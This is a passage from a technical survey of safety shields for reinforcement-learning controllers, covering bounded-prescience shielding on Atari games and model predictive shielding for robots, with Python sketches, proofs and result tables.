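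The main way to keep the model small is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. In the Pacman example, the maze has 28 free cells, each of which may or may not still hold a coin, so there are up to 2²⁸, or about 268 million, arrangements of coins for every placement of Pacman and the ghost. Coins don't affect whether the ghost catches Pacman, and leaving them out reduces the model to 4,624 states. This approach helps less in a crowded street, where nearly everything that moves matters for safety.

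The designer must leave out only irrelevant details and model the rest accurately. Carr and colleagues state how accurate the model must be when the specification only lists states to avoid and permits no risk. As with the tank, the model must include every possible transition, but the probabilities may be wrong or missing. A missing transition can make the shield allow an unsafe action, while an extra one causes needless overrides at worst. A shield that permits some risk also needs the true probabilities or intervals that contain them.

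No solver can check any of this, because it works only on the model it receives. In the survey article's example of a vision system, a shield can ensure that the system never enters a state labelled "collision", but not that the camera software recognizes the obstacle. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, and argue that it is unavoidable whenever the set of safe actions depends on the state of the environment.

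## Searching the simulator a few steps ahead: Atari games

Researchers run games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, on Stella, a program that imitates the console's hardware on an ordinary computer. Stella serves as an exact model of each game, so safety engineers don't have to write one. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes software that connects Stella to a learned controller, which sends joystick moves and receives the screen image and the score. The software can also save and restore the complete state of a game, so a safeguard can try out a few moves and then return to the saved state.

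A solver that sweeps backward through all states is impractical for Atari games, because the console's 128 bytes of memory can take 2¹⁰²⁴ different values and the rules of each game exist only as machine code. Giacobbe and colleagues instead search forward from the current state. They call their method bounded-prescience shielding because it looks ahead only a fixed number of steps, H. Check (b) in the toy car example was a small version of this method.

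### What counts as unsafe

The emulator supplies the model but not the specification. For that, Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties covering about 30 games. Each property is a labelling function, a short program that marks a state as safe or unsafe. Interpreting the console's memory proved difficult even for simple properties, so the programs mostly use information that a player would have:

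- Many properties use the number of lives. A state is unsafe if the player has just lost one.
- Some use the score. In *Boxing*, the program adds up the points lost and reports a knockout at −100.
- Others look for pixels of a certain colour in a certain place, or track objects across the screen. This took the most work and is the most prone to mistakes.

A mistake in a labelling function is as harmful as a wrong formula in a declarative shield, because the search then checks for the wrong condition.

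The properties differ greatly in difficulty. One treats every throw in *Bowling* that isn't a strike as unsafe, which few human players could satisfy. Giacobbe and colleagues call the properties at the easier end shallow. A property is shallow if, at most 10 frames before any violation, there was still a way to play safely. The console shows 60 frames per second, so 10 frames last a sixth of a second.

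Their main example of a shallow property is not overheating the gun in *Assault*. The player shoots at alien ships, and firing too often in a short time overheats the gun, so the player loses a life. A bar at the bottom of the screen shows the heat. Even in the last frame before the gun overheats, the player can prevent it by not firing. Giacobbe and colleagues' conference poster lists three more shallow properties: not stepping off the court in *Double Dunk*, not running out of fuel in *Gravitar* and not surfacing too early in *Seaquest*.

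A separate label, "minimal", marks properties that a controller must satisfy to reach even 10% of a human's score, such as hitting at least one pin in *Bowling*. These properties are usually easy but not necessarily shallow.

### How the controllers behaved without a shield

Giacobbe and colleagues first tested trained controllers without a shield. They used seven sets of controllers from five training methods, some of which had more than one implementation. All of the controllers date from before 2021, so the results are a baseline for judging the shield but don't show what current controllers can do.

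Each test began with a short period without input, and varying its length gave 30 starting states per game. After that, both the game and the controller were deterministic, so each starting state led to exactly one course of play. A controller satisfied a property only if none of the 30 runs reached an unsafe state. The test is exact for those 30 starting states, but a controller that passes could still reach an unsafe state from a different one.

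The 43 properties and seven sets of controllers gave 301 combinations, and the controller satisfied the property in 72 of them. Of the 43 properties, 24 held for none of the controllers and only 4 held for all of them. Three of those 4 were minimal properties, which is unsurprising because a controller that violates one hardly scores at all. In most combinations, either all 30 runs were safe or none were.

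All the controllers overheated the gun in *Assault*. The game penalizes overheating by taking a life, just as it does when the player is shot, and avoiding it requires almost no foresight. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest that training for a high average reward may be a poor fit for a requirement that must hold every time. Controllers with higher scores tended to have more safe runs (a correlation of 0.69), but no training method reached 50% safety.

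### The definition and the search

A path is a sequence of states and actions, and it is safe if every state on it is safe. Giacobbe and colleagues call a controller bounded safe, for a bound of H steps, if in every state at least one of these conditions holds:

- The chosen action begins at least one safe path of H steps.
- No safe path of H steps exists from that state.

The second condition covers the case where the search finds no way out. Any action then satisfies the definition.

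The shield turns an existing controller into one that is bounded safe. The procedure might look like this in Python, with `unsafe` as the labelling function and `rank` returning the controller's actions from most to least preferred:

```python
def has_safe_path(game, controller, action, steps):
    saved = game.save_state()
    game.step(action)
    if unsafe(game):
        safe = False
    elif steps == 1 or game.is_over():
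        safe = True
    else:
        safe = any(has_safe_path(game, controller, a, steps - 1)
                   for a in controller.rank(game))
    game.restore_state(saved)
    return safe

def shielded_action(game, controller, H):
    ranking = controller.rank(game)
    for action in ranking:
        if has_safe_path(game, controller, action, H):
            return action
    return ranking[0]        # no safe path: the controller decides
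```

The search starts from the guess that the controller will behave safely. It simulates the controller's favourite action, then its favourite action in the resulting state, and so on for H steps. If no violation occurs, the action passes and the search is over. If one does occur, the search goes back to an earlier saved state and tries another action there. The controller's favourite first action fails only when every continuation of it has failed, and the shield then tries the next action in the ranking. If the whole ranking fails, the controller gets its original choice. (The formal definition counts H states along a path, whereas the description of the algorithm counts H simulated steps. The code follows the description.)

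When the heat bar in *Assault* is almost full and the controller ranks firing highest, the first simulated step overheats the gun. No later action can undo that, so the shield rejects firing and takes the highest-ranked action that begins a safe path. Whether the ship moves left or right still depends on the controller's ranking.

The introduction to the same paper describes a stricter test, in which an action passes only if *all* the paths that begin with it are safe. The short conference version by Giacobbe and colleagues repeats this. The formal definition and the algorithm require only one safe path, and they are the better guide, because the stricter test can keep the shield from preventing a crash. For example, when the toy car is at (9, 4) and the search covers 4 steps, braking is the only safe action. The stricter test rejects braking too, because the car could brake once and then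 accelerate into the wall. With every action rejected, the shield would return control to the controller, which holds its speed and crashes.

### Results with a bound of five steps

Giacobbe and colleagues applied the shield with H = 5 to two kinds of controller without training them further. One was the deep Q-network (DQN), the type of network that steered the simulated car around the block in Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments. The other was the implicit quantile network (IQN), a later design that had produced the largest number of safe runs in the first study. The researchers again ran each game from 30 starting states.

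With the shield on, both kinds of controller satisfied every shallow property in all 30 runs. The paper's introduction reports that a bound of 3 steps was enough for the violated properties its authors considered simple. The shield also made the controller satisfy some harder properties, mainly ones it had satisfied from most starting states without the shield.

Many other properties had no safe runs with or without the shield. This was true of 26 of the 43 properties for the DQN controllers and 21 for the IQN controllers. The results could therefore show an effect of the shield on at most 17 properties for DQN and 22 for IQN. The paper's conclusion that the shield improves the safety of all agents "across all games" is too strong for these results.

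A shield that scored 0% may still have prevented some deaths. A single lost life in a five-minute game makes the whole run count as unsafe, so a shield that prevented four deaths out of five would still score 0%. Counting violations per minute would have distinguished a shield that helps a little from one that doesn't help at all.

This pattern is consistent with the limits of a short search. If a controller plays well apart from an occasional bad move, replacing that move is enough to keep the run safe. But a controller that regularly gets into positions it can't escape survives at most a few frames longer, because the search detects danger only when it is close.

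Shielding raised scores only marginally on average, even though higher-scoring controllers tended to be safer (the correlation was 0.69). Giacobbe and colleagues suggest that this small gain may be why training leaves the violations in place.

### What the search costs

The joystick and its button allow 18 different actions. If n actions are available at each step, there are up to n^H paths of H steps, and for 18 actions and 5 steps that makes

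18⁵ = 1,889,568.

Because the paths share their beginnings, trying them all takes about 2 million simulated steps. In 2012, Bellemare and colleagues reported that the emulator could run at up to 6,000 frames per second. At that speed, with one frame per step, choosing one joystick move would take more than five minutes. Searching a sixth step ahead would multiply the time by 18.

The shield seldom has to do this much work. Unsafe states are relatively rare, and as long as the controller's own plan is safe, the shield simulates 5 steps instead of 2 million. A violation near the end of the simulated run can often be avoided with a small detour, and the shield also stores unsafe paths from one time step to the next. As with the toy car, rejecting an action takes more computation than accepting one, here because the shield has to rule out up to 18⁴ = 104,976 continuations. The search goes through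 all the paths from a state only if none of them is safe or the only safe one comes last. If none is safe, the work is wasted, since the shield then returns the controller's original action anyway.

Even so, the computing time that Giacobbe and colleagues measured grew exponentially with H. Some of this growth is avoidable because, as Bellemare and colleagues point out, some of the 18 actions sometimes have the same effect in most games. In *Beam Rider*, for example, pulling the joystick down does nothing, and pressing the button has no effect while a shot is in flight. Their planning program compares the emulator states that the actions produce and keeps only one action for each distinct state. If 6 distinct actions remained at each step, 5 steps would give 7,776 paths.

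Programs that play for points look further ahead by searching selectively. *Planning for Novelty* (2021) describes a program that continues from a simulated state only if some byte of the console's memory holds a value that the search has not seen there before. This lets the search reach rewards far in the future. The program beat a standard selective search method in 31 of 54 games and lost to it in 19.

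A shield could use a selective search to confirm that an action is safe, since this requires finding only one safe path, and the search may find one at a horizon too long for any exhaustive search to cover. But if the search finds no safe path, it may have missed one. Such a shield would therefore override some actions needlessly, and it might find no acceptable action in states that still had a safe way out.

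### The ball that has already left the hand

Some violations can't be prevented by any lookahead that is practical to compute. In *Bowling*, for example, one of the minimal properties requires each throw to hit at least one pin. If the player aims badly, the ball rolls down the lane for hundreds of frames before it misses.

If the shield looks 5 steps ahead when the controller is about to make such a throw, the simulation shows only the ball leaving the player's hand and beginning to roll. Nothing unsafe happens in those steps, so the shield allows the throw. The search continues to find no violation until the ball is almost level with the pins. By then every path leads to a violation, so the shield allows any action. The controller therefore meets the definition of bounded safety throughout, even though the ball misses all the pins.

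The toy car's top speed set a horizon beyond which a longer search added nothing. A game like *Bowling* also has such a horizon, but it is hundreds of frames long. Bellemare and colleagues calculate that looking ahead one second (60 frames) would take 18⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, simulated steps. Merging identical states would greatly reduce this number while the joystick has no effect on the ball, but most games don't leave the player idle for so long.

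Shallow and deep violations can occur in the same game. In *Seaquest*, surfacing too early is a shallow violation, because the submarine can stay below until the last moment. Running out of oxygen can be a deep one. A submarine far below the surface is doomed once it has too little oxygen left for the way up, which may be many frames before the oxygen runs out. Bellemare and colleagues saw a similar limit in a planner that tried all moves up to a fixed budget. It could look ahead about a third of a second, which was enough in many games to avoid death and collect nearby rewards, but surfacing in *Seaquest* requires planning far more than one second ahead.

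The precomputed shield of Alshiekh and colleagues enforced both *Seaquest* rules. Its designers had supplied a specification and an abstraction that dealt with oxygen directly, so it didn't have to discover the danger by simulation. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) says that a classical shield of this kind resembles a bounded-prescience shield with an infinite horizon. However, somebody has to build an abstraction for each game to use a classical shield, whereas the bounded-prescience search needs only a labelling function.

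### What a perfect emulator leaves out

In these experiments the model and the environment were the same program, so the shield always started from the exact state of the game and its simulations were never wrong. The results therefore measure only the effect of a limited horizon, not false passes caused by a faulty model or a misread sensor.

According to Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, the original console also had no source of randomness, and a game on the emulator always unfolds the same way if the player makes the same moves. Starting with a random period of inactivity changes only the first state.

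A method can depend heavily on the emulator being deterministic. A program called the Brute remembers the best sequence of moves found so far and replays it with occasional variations. In the game *Asterix*, it averaged 6,909 points, about twice as many as a DQN controller. The test was then repeated with "sticky actions", which give the emulator a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action and ignoring the new one. The Brute's average fell to 308 points, while the DQN controller's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

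A bounded-prescience shield treats a simulated run as a forecast of what will happen. Giacobbe and colleagues discuss sticky actions but ran their tests with random starts only. With sticky actions, their definition of safety would become too weak, because it requires only that a safe path exist among the possible transitions, and some of those paths would be safe only by luck. Suppose a path depends on five changes of joystick position in a row, and the emulator carries out each change on time with probability 0.75. The shield would accept this path even though the chance that all five happen on time is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. A sound version would have to require, as the precomputed shields do, that the controller's choices keep it safe however the environment responds.

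The game is also paused while the shield searches, which took about 15 seconds per move with the planners of Bellemare and colleagues. If the game kept running at 60 frames per second, an emulator that runs at 6,000 frames per second could simulate only 100 frames for each frame of play. That is plenty to confirm that the controller's own plan is safe, but far too few to search exhaustively before rejecting an action.

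*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup without these conveniences. A robot moves a real joystick, and the controller watches the game through a camera. The emulator still runs the game and could simulate it, but a shield would also have to predict when the robot will have moved the joystick, and no command can restore the robot to an earlier state.

Most physical machines have no emulator, and He and colleagues count the need for a simulator at runtime among the method's main disadvantages. One response is to train a neural network to predict what happens next and search its predictions instead, as Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) did in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, using the safety labels for *Assault* and *Seaquest*. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues provide the labelled games in their public code repository, *bounded-prescience*,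 so that other researchers can test their own controllers on them.

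## Checking that a backup controller can still recover

In the Atari experiments, the search accepted an action once it had found five steps without a violation, even if a violation was certain on the sixth. Model predictive shielding, which Bastani proposed for robots in 2019, also requires the simulated run to reach a state from which a backup controller can keep the robot safe forever. Check (c) for the toy car, which continued until the car stood still, was a small version of this method.

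The designer supplies a model of the robot, a backup controller and an invariant set, which is a set of safe states that the robot never leaves while the backup controller is in charge. For the toy car, the invariant set contains every state with speed 0 and a gap of at least 0, because a stationary car with its brakes on stays where it is. The shield then needs only a few lines of Python, where `N` is the horizon:

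```python
def is_recoverable(state, N):
    for _ in range(N):
        if in_invariant_set(state):
            return True
        if unsafe(state):
            return False
        state = model(state, backup(state))
    return False

def shielded_action(state, N):
    proposal = learned(state)
    if is_recoverable(model(state, proposal), N):
        return proposal
    return backup(state)
```

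If the check fails, the backup controller acts for one step, and then the shield checks the learned controller's next proposal. A recovery can therefore end early. For example, a running robot that has started to slow down can speed up again as soon as a proposal passes.

### Why a finite simulation gives a guarantee without a time limit

Bastani proves by induction that the shielded robot is in a recoverable state at every step. The robot starts in the invariant set, where every state is recoverable because the backup controller has already reached its goal. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the proposal passes the check, the robot moves to a state that the check has just shown to be recoverable. If the proposal fails, the backup controller takes one step along its safe route into the invariant set. The remaining route is safe and one step shorter, so the next state is also recoverable.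 If the robot is already in the invariant set, the backup controller keeps it there. Since every recoverable state is safe, the robot never enters an unsafe one.

Each simulation covers only a limited time, and the invariant set covers all the time after that. The designer has to prove that the set is invariant only once, before the robot runs.

When a proposed action fails the check, the proof relies on the current state being recoverable, which the shield established one step earlier, and uses nothing from the failed check. A check can therefore fail for any reason without endangering the robot, and Bastani points out that a check that runs out of time can count as failed. At worst, the shield overrides an action needlessly. However, the backup controller's action must still be ready in time.

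The proof has four premises:

- The dynamics are known and deterministic. The robot must arrive in exactly the state that the simulation predicted, and a gust of wind could push it somewhere else.
- Perception is accurate. The robot may enter a building it has never seen before, but it must know where the walls are when it runs the check. If a sensor misses a wall, the simulated recovery may lead straight through it.
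- The robot starts in the invariant set, for example at rest. The induction would also work from any other recoverable state. From a state that isn't recoverable, the backup controller has no proven route to safety.
- The set really is invariant. A car parked on a slope with slipping brakes has speed 0 for a moment, but it doesn't stay there.

### Building the backup controller

For many robots, the invariant set can be built around an equilibrium, a state that does not change under some constant action. Bastani's examples include a walking robot standing upright and a quadcopter hovering. His experiments use the cart-pole, a cart with a pole hinged on top. The controller accelerates the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The equilibrium is a motionless cart with the pole perfectly upright.

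This equilibrium is unstable, because the slightest push topples the pole. The backup controller therefore needs a stabilising part that corrects small deviations. Bastani uses a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard feedback controller whose action is proportional to the deviation from the equilibrium. The LQR is optimal for a linear approximation of the dynamics. That approximation is good only close to the equilibrium, so the designer has to find out how far away the LQR still works.

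The method for this uses a function V that measures how far the state is from the equilibrium. A solver looks for a number ε such that the following two conditions hold for every state with V ≤ ε:

- The state is safe.
- One step under the LQR does not increase V.

The states with V ≤ ε then form an invariant set, since V starts at or below ε and can never rise.

A system with one state variable x shows how the two conditions limit the region. Suppose the stabilising controller changes a deviation x to x/2 + x³ at the next step, and deviations above 0.6 in either direction are unsafe. Let V = x². Each step multiplies x by 1/2 + x², so V does not increase as long as x² ≤ 1/2, which means deviations up to about 0.71. The safety limit is stricter and gives ε = 0.6² = 0.36. A deviation of 0.6 shrinks to 0.516 at the next step, but a deviation of 0.8 grows to 0.912 and keeps growing.

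With four state variables, no formula directly gives the region from which the backup controller can recover. The conditions require certain polynomials to be non-negative everywhere, which is hard to check in general. Bastani's solver looks for a way to write each polynomial as a sum of squares, which is never negative. This stricter test is tractable, but the solver may return a region smaller than the largest possible one. For the cart-pole, the solver used a polynomial approximation of the dynamics, so the proof strictly applies only to the approximation. The cart's dynamics don't depend on its position, so one region, shifted to the cart's current position, works for the whole track.

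The other part of the backup controller is a recovery policy, which brings the robot from its current state into the invariant set. For a car, it may only need to brake. For other robots, Bastani suggests training it by reinforcement learning, starting from states that the learned controller visits and rewarding it for reaching an equilibrium. The recovery policy can be a neural network without weakening the guarantee, because the shield simulates what the network will do from the state being checked. If the simulated recovery fails, the shield rejects the proposed action, so a poor recovery policy causes more overrides but no crashes.

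### The cart-pole experiments

The learned controller had to move the cart to the right at a speed of 0.1, and the specification limited the pole's angle to 0.15 radians, or about 8.6 degrees. Bastani trained the learned controller and the recovery policy, each a small neural network with 200 hidden units, on runs of 200 steps. The shield used a horizon of N = 100. For comparison, he tested the learned controller alone and a shield without a recovery policy, which accepts a proposal only if the next state is already in the invariant set.

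The next table gives the share of visited states that were safe, estimated from 100 random runs, and ranks the controllers by distance travelled.

| Controller | Safe, 200 steps | Safe, 1,000 steps | Distance in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 100% | see below | longest |
| Full shield | 100% | 100% | shorter |
| Shield without recovery policy | 100% | 100% | shortest |

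The learned controller did not need the shield on runs of the length it had trained for, and the shield only slowed it down. On longer runs, which tested conditions that differed from training, the cart stayed safe only with the shield.

How badly it failed is unclear. The final version of Bastani's paper reports safety of "essentially zero", while earlier versions report 0.45. Both figures are far below 100%, but only the earlier one fits the paper's own definition of safety. Zero is hard to reconcile with the other results, because a controller that is safe for the first 200 steps of a 1,000-step run should be safe for at least a fifth of the run.

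Without a recovery policy, the cart barely moved, because the shield could not let it leave the invariant set. Most of the shield's usefulness therefore comes from the recovery policy, although the guarantee doesn't depend on how good that policy is.

Bastani also tried to verify the learned controller in advance, which would have made the shield unnecessary. He estimates that one method would need more than 10³⁰ years for 200 steps, extrapolating from the growth in computing time between runs of 10 and 20 steps. A second method replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation and adds a bound on the error, but the bound grew so quickly that the method could not prove safety for even 3 steps.

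This is an extrapolation from short runs, not a measurement, and the two approaches check different things. Verification covers all the starting states at once and needs no computation at runtime. The shield checks only the current state, simulating at most about 100 steps, and must repeat this at every step. It also depends on some verification in advance, though only of a simple controller near an equilibrium. Checking at runtime helps most in unfamiliar surroundings, because the shield can use just the obstacles that are there, while a verifier would have to treat the position of every possible obstacle as part of the state.

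### Searching for a plan instead of running a fixed backup

A fixed backup controller offers one way out of each state. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, let a solver look for one instead. Their method comes from model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Without disturbances, the solver's problem at each step is:

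minimise |u₀ − proposed action| over all plans u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}

subject to:

- the plan starts from the current state and follows the model,
- all states and actions stay within their limits,
- the state after N steps lies in a known safe set.

If the proposed action can begin such a plan, the minimum is 0 and the system executes the action unchanged. Otherwise, it executes the closest action that can begin one. The solver therefore checks the proposed action and finds any replacement in a single computation.

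With the 2-step braking check, the toy car at (20, 2) alternated between speeds 1 and 2. When plans have 3 steps and must end at rest, the solver still rejects acceleration, because a car at speed 3 can't stop in the 2 remaining steps. But holding speed 2 and then braking twice is a valid plan. Holding is closer to the proposed acceleration than braking is, so the car stays at speed 2 instead of alternating. For a car that can also steer, a plan may combine braking and steering.

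The safety argument again depends on always having one known way to reach safety. If the solver finds no plan at the next step, the system follows the remaining N−1 steps of the last plan, which lead into the safe set. A controller known to work in the safe set then takes over. As soon as the solver finds a new plan, the learned controller can influence the system again.

If the final set is invariant, this emergency rule is unnecessary, because the solver can always make a new plan of N steps by taking the rest of the old plan and adding one step inside the set. For the toy car, the extra step is standing still.

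The linear version also allows for disturbances of limited size. A feedback controller steers the real state back toward the plan, and the designer calculates in advance how far the state can drift from it. The plan must stay at least this far from every limit. Control engineers call the region within this distance of the plan a tube.

Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated a weight on a spring with a damper, using a model whose parameters were 20% off. From 600 measurements, they calculated a tube that they estimated would hold for all disturbances with probability 0.97. The filter changed a test signal only when the system neared the edge of the safe region. Without the filter, the same signal pushed the system past a limit within the first few steps.

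The safe set can also grow during operation. For a linear system with convex limits, if the solver has found plans from several states, a plan also exists from every state between them. All of these states can be added to the safe set, where later plans may end. In the example, the set covered a significant part of the state space after 115 steps.

### A model estimated from data

Few robots have linear dynamics. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) extends the method to nonlinear systems and to models that improve as data come in. As added precautions, its filter accepts only plans that stay where the model's estimated error is small, and it narrows the limits a little more with each predicted step because predictions become less reliable further ahead.

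The test used a pendulum that starts hanging down at 0 degrees and has to swing up to 180. It may not go beyond 185, so it can overshoot by only 5 degrees. The final safe set contained only slow movements within 30 degrees of the lowest point, so every plan had to include a way back down. The narrowing was 2% at the first predicted step and, by the paper's formula, about 38% at the twentieth and last. After 8 attempts, or 30 seconds, the pendulum reached the top without having broken a limit. The filter intervened less often as the model became more accurate. The same learning method without the filter broke the limits.

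The theorem behind this result guarantees that, for any chosen amount of narrowing, some error bound is small enough to keep the system safe at all times with the required probability, provided a plan exists at the start. But it doesn't give the value of that bound. Wabersich and Zeilinger recommend lowering the permitted error until all simulated runs stay within the limits, and they also set the pendulum's parameters by simulation. The pendulum's safety therefore depends on how well those simulations covered the possible errors.

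A real system may also deviate from its model by more than the designer allowed for. It can then reach a state where the solver finds no new plan and the old one no longer fits. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations can make such a filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that penalises violations of the limits instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution. That solution leads the system back toward the states where the original filter works. The filter therefore still has a sensible action to apply after its guarantee has lapsed, but the system may violate its limits on the way back.

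### Random disturbances

Random disturbances break the first premise of Bastani's proof at every step, since a single simulation shows only one of many possible recoveries. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, therefore simulate many. Their backup controller plans a route to an equilibrium and then replans at every step to stay close to it. The shield checks a proposal as follows:

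1. It computes the state that the proposal would lead to without a disturbance, and plans a route from there to an equilibrium.
2. It simulates the backup controller many times along this route, with different random disturbances.
3. For each time step, it fits a box around the deviations from the route that occurred in the simulations.
4. It accepts the proposal only if the route with these boxes around it is safe throughout and ends inside the invariant set.

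The boxes form a tube again, but here they come from samples instead of a calculation.

Two kinds of error are now possible. The real disturbance may push the robot out of a box, and the sample may have been unrepresentative, so that the box is too small. Li and Bastani prove that a box for one time step misses the real state with probability at most ε, except for a chance δ of an unlucky sample, if the number of simulations M satisfies

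M ≥ (n · ln(2eM/n) + ln(4/δ)) / ε²

where n is the number of state variables. For a cart-pole with n = 4, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this comes to about 630,000 simulated recoveries for a single check. The formula is pessimistic. A textbook argument about the smallest box around a sample gives (2n/ε) · ln(2n/δ), or about 7,200. Both error probabilities must then be multiplied by the number of time steps in the recovery, including the first.

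The guarantee covers one step at a time. If the current state is recoverable with high probability, the next state very probably is too. The guarantee does not extend to an unlimited run, because a large disturbance may come at any step. If the robot had a 0.001 chance per step of entering a state it could not recover from, the probability that it could still recover after 1,000 steps would be only 0.37. Li and Bastani note that no stronger guarantee is possible under their assumptions. A guarantee for an unlimited run, such as the one for the linear filter, requires a limit on the size of the disturbances.

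To make the method fast enough for their experiments, they took two shortcuts. They calculated the boxes once, from a fixed starting state, and reused them everywhere. They also estimated the invariant set from long simulated runs without proving that it is invariant. They acknowledge that these shortcuts break the theoretical guarantee, but it would have been weak anyway because they ran too few simulations. With 1,500 simulations and δ = 0.001, ε is about 16% per time step by their formula and 5% by the textbook one. Over a recovery of 20 steps, either figure adds up to more than 100%, so the guarantee would not rule out any failure rate.

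The evidence for the method therefore comes from experiments. Li and Bastani tested it on a cart-pole and on two simulated particles that had to reach a goal among random obstacles. One particle could accelerate in any direction, and the other had to steer like a car. Small random disturbances acted on the speeds. Li and Bastani ran 50 scenarios with 3 random seeds in each setting.

The learned controllers alone were often unsafe. Bastani's original shield, which simulates a single recovery without disturbances, was only slightly safer, even though it is provably safe when the model is exact. The robust shield had no violations. On the hardest task, a particle that steers like a car, it lowered the probability of reaching the goal by about 20%. A variant whose backup controller used a linear approximation of the dynamics was just as safe, but on the two nonlinear systems it took over more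 often and reached the goal much less often.

There were no violations in 150 runs, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2% per run at 95% confidence. All the runs were simulated, and Li and Bastani say their program is too slow for production systems even with the shortcuts.

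## Choosing a better corrective action

Bastani's proof only requires that the backup controller's action keep the robot in a recoverable state, and for many robots the simplest such action is braking. But braking can also prevent the robot from finishing its task. Suppose a delivery robot is heading for a goal behind a pillar, and its learned controller outputs an action that would drive it straight ahead. The backup controller brakes, and the robot stops in front of the pillar. At the next step the state has hardly changed, so the learned controller outputs the same action and the shield rejects it again. The robot never reaches the goal, although it had room to drive round the pillar.

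*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) attributes such frequent overrides to learned controllers that ignore safety. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) keeps Bastani's check but replaces the correction. Its shield looks for a safe action that also makes progress on the task, and the learned controller then trains on these actions.

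### Recovery regret

Banerjee and colleagues measure the cost of a poor correction by what they call recovery regret. For each state in which the shield steps in, they compare the most reward the robot could still earn from there with the most it could earn after one step under the backup controller. Recovery regret is the average of this difference over the states that the robot visits, and states without an override count as 0:

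RR = E[ I(s) · (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, backup(s))) ]

Here I(s) is 1 if the shield overrides the proposal in state s and 0 otherwise. V\*(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from s, and Q\*(s, a) is the highest total obtainable from s if the robot first takes action a. These totals weight a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The average weights the visited states the same way.

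Suppose the robot at the pillar gets a reward of −1 for every step, going around the pillar takes 4 steps, and γ = 0.99. Then V\* is −(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³) ≈ −3.94. If the robot halts for one step first, the value is −1 + 0.99 × (−3.94) ≈ −4.90, so the regret in this state is about 0.96.

The regret of 0.96 seems small because its definition assumes perfect driving after a single halt. But the robot halts at every step and loses 0.96 each time. Its total reward is −100, about 96 less than the best route's. This difference is the regret divided by 1 − γ, and by a standard identity the same division always gives the total reward lost through overrides.

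### Searching for a safe detour

Dynamic model predictive shielding tests each proposal exactly as Bastani's shield does. If the test fails, a planner looks for the sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ that maximises

R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

where R is the reward for a single step. Every state the plan passes through must be recoverable. The last term, Q, is the learned controller's own estimate of the reward still to come, which the training algorithm produces anyway. It lets a short plan take distant consequences into account. In one illustration by Banerjee and colleagues, two routes round an obstacle look equally good within the planner's horizon, but one of them later runs through a puddle that lowers the reward. The puddle lies beyond the horizon, and only the learned estimate steers the plan to the other side.

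If the robot had only a few possible actions, the planner could try every sequence. In Python, with `is_recoverable` as before and `N` as the horizon of that check:

```python
def best_plan(state, n):
    if n == 0:
        return max(Q(state, a) for a in actions), None
    best_value, best_action = -inf, None
    for a in actions:
        next_state = model(state, a)
        if is_recoverable(next_state, N):
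            future, _ = best_plan(next_state, n - 1)
            value = reward(state, a) + gamma * future
            if value > best_value:
                best_value, best_action = value, a
    return best_value, best_action

def shielded_action(state, n):
    proposal = learned(state)
    if is_recoverable(model(state, proposal), N):
        return proposal
    _, action = best_plan(state, n)
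    return backup(state) if action is None else action
```

A real robot can accelerate by any amount within its limits, so no program can try every action. Banerjee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of simulated states from the current one. In each round, the search follows a path through the tree, favouring branches with a high average reward or few visits. At the end of the path, it samples ten new actions, keeps those that lead to recoverable states and rates them with Q. It then updates the average reward of every branch on the path. After 100 rounds, the robot takes the first action of the best path, and the learned controller proposes the next action.

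The safety proof still holds because the planned action, like the backup action, leads to a recoverable state, so a bad plan can waste time but can't cause a crash. A safe first action always exists, since the backup controller's own action is safe, but the search may not find one among its ten samples. In that case, the shield applies the backup controller's action.

### Learning from the corrections

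During training, the learner records a large penalty for each rejected proposal and credits the reward to the action the robot actually took, as it can under a fixed shield. The credited actions are steps of a detour rather than the retreats a plain backup would produce.

The training algorithm, TD3, can learn from actions that the controller didn't choose. As the controller learns the detours, its estimate Q improves, and the planner then finds better detours. The planner's reliance on Q is a weakness early in training, when the estimates are still poor.

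### Thirteen simulated tasks

Banerjee and colleagues compared their shield, with n = 5, to Bastani's on 13 tasks. In five, the surroundings never change. The other eight are four tasks with moving obstacles, each run with two vehicles. One vehicle can accelerate in any direction, and the other steers by driving its two wheels at different speeds. The researchers trained each controller with five random seeds and tested it in ten runs per seed. The table gives the averages for the tasks with moving obstacles, with the planning shield's result before the plain shield's.

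| Task | Vehicle | Overrides per run | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling obstacles | any direction | 9.3 / 144.1 | 13.2 / −1.3 |
| One rotating wall | any direction | 0.1 / 0.2 | 11.6 / 11.6 |
| Two rotating walls | any direction | 4.5 / 28.3 | 12.7 / 11.5 |
| Two thick rotating walls | any direction | 24.2 / 239.8 | 13.0 / −0.9 |
| Circling obstacles | two wheels | 105.2 / 144.9 | 7.4 / 6.3 |
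| One rotating wall | two wheels | 3.1 / 7.4 | 11.5 / 11.4 |
| Two rotating walls | two wheels | 5.5 / 52.5 | 13.1 / 10.9 |
| Two thick rotating walls | two wheels | 18.4 / 106.2 | 13.0 / 8.5 |

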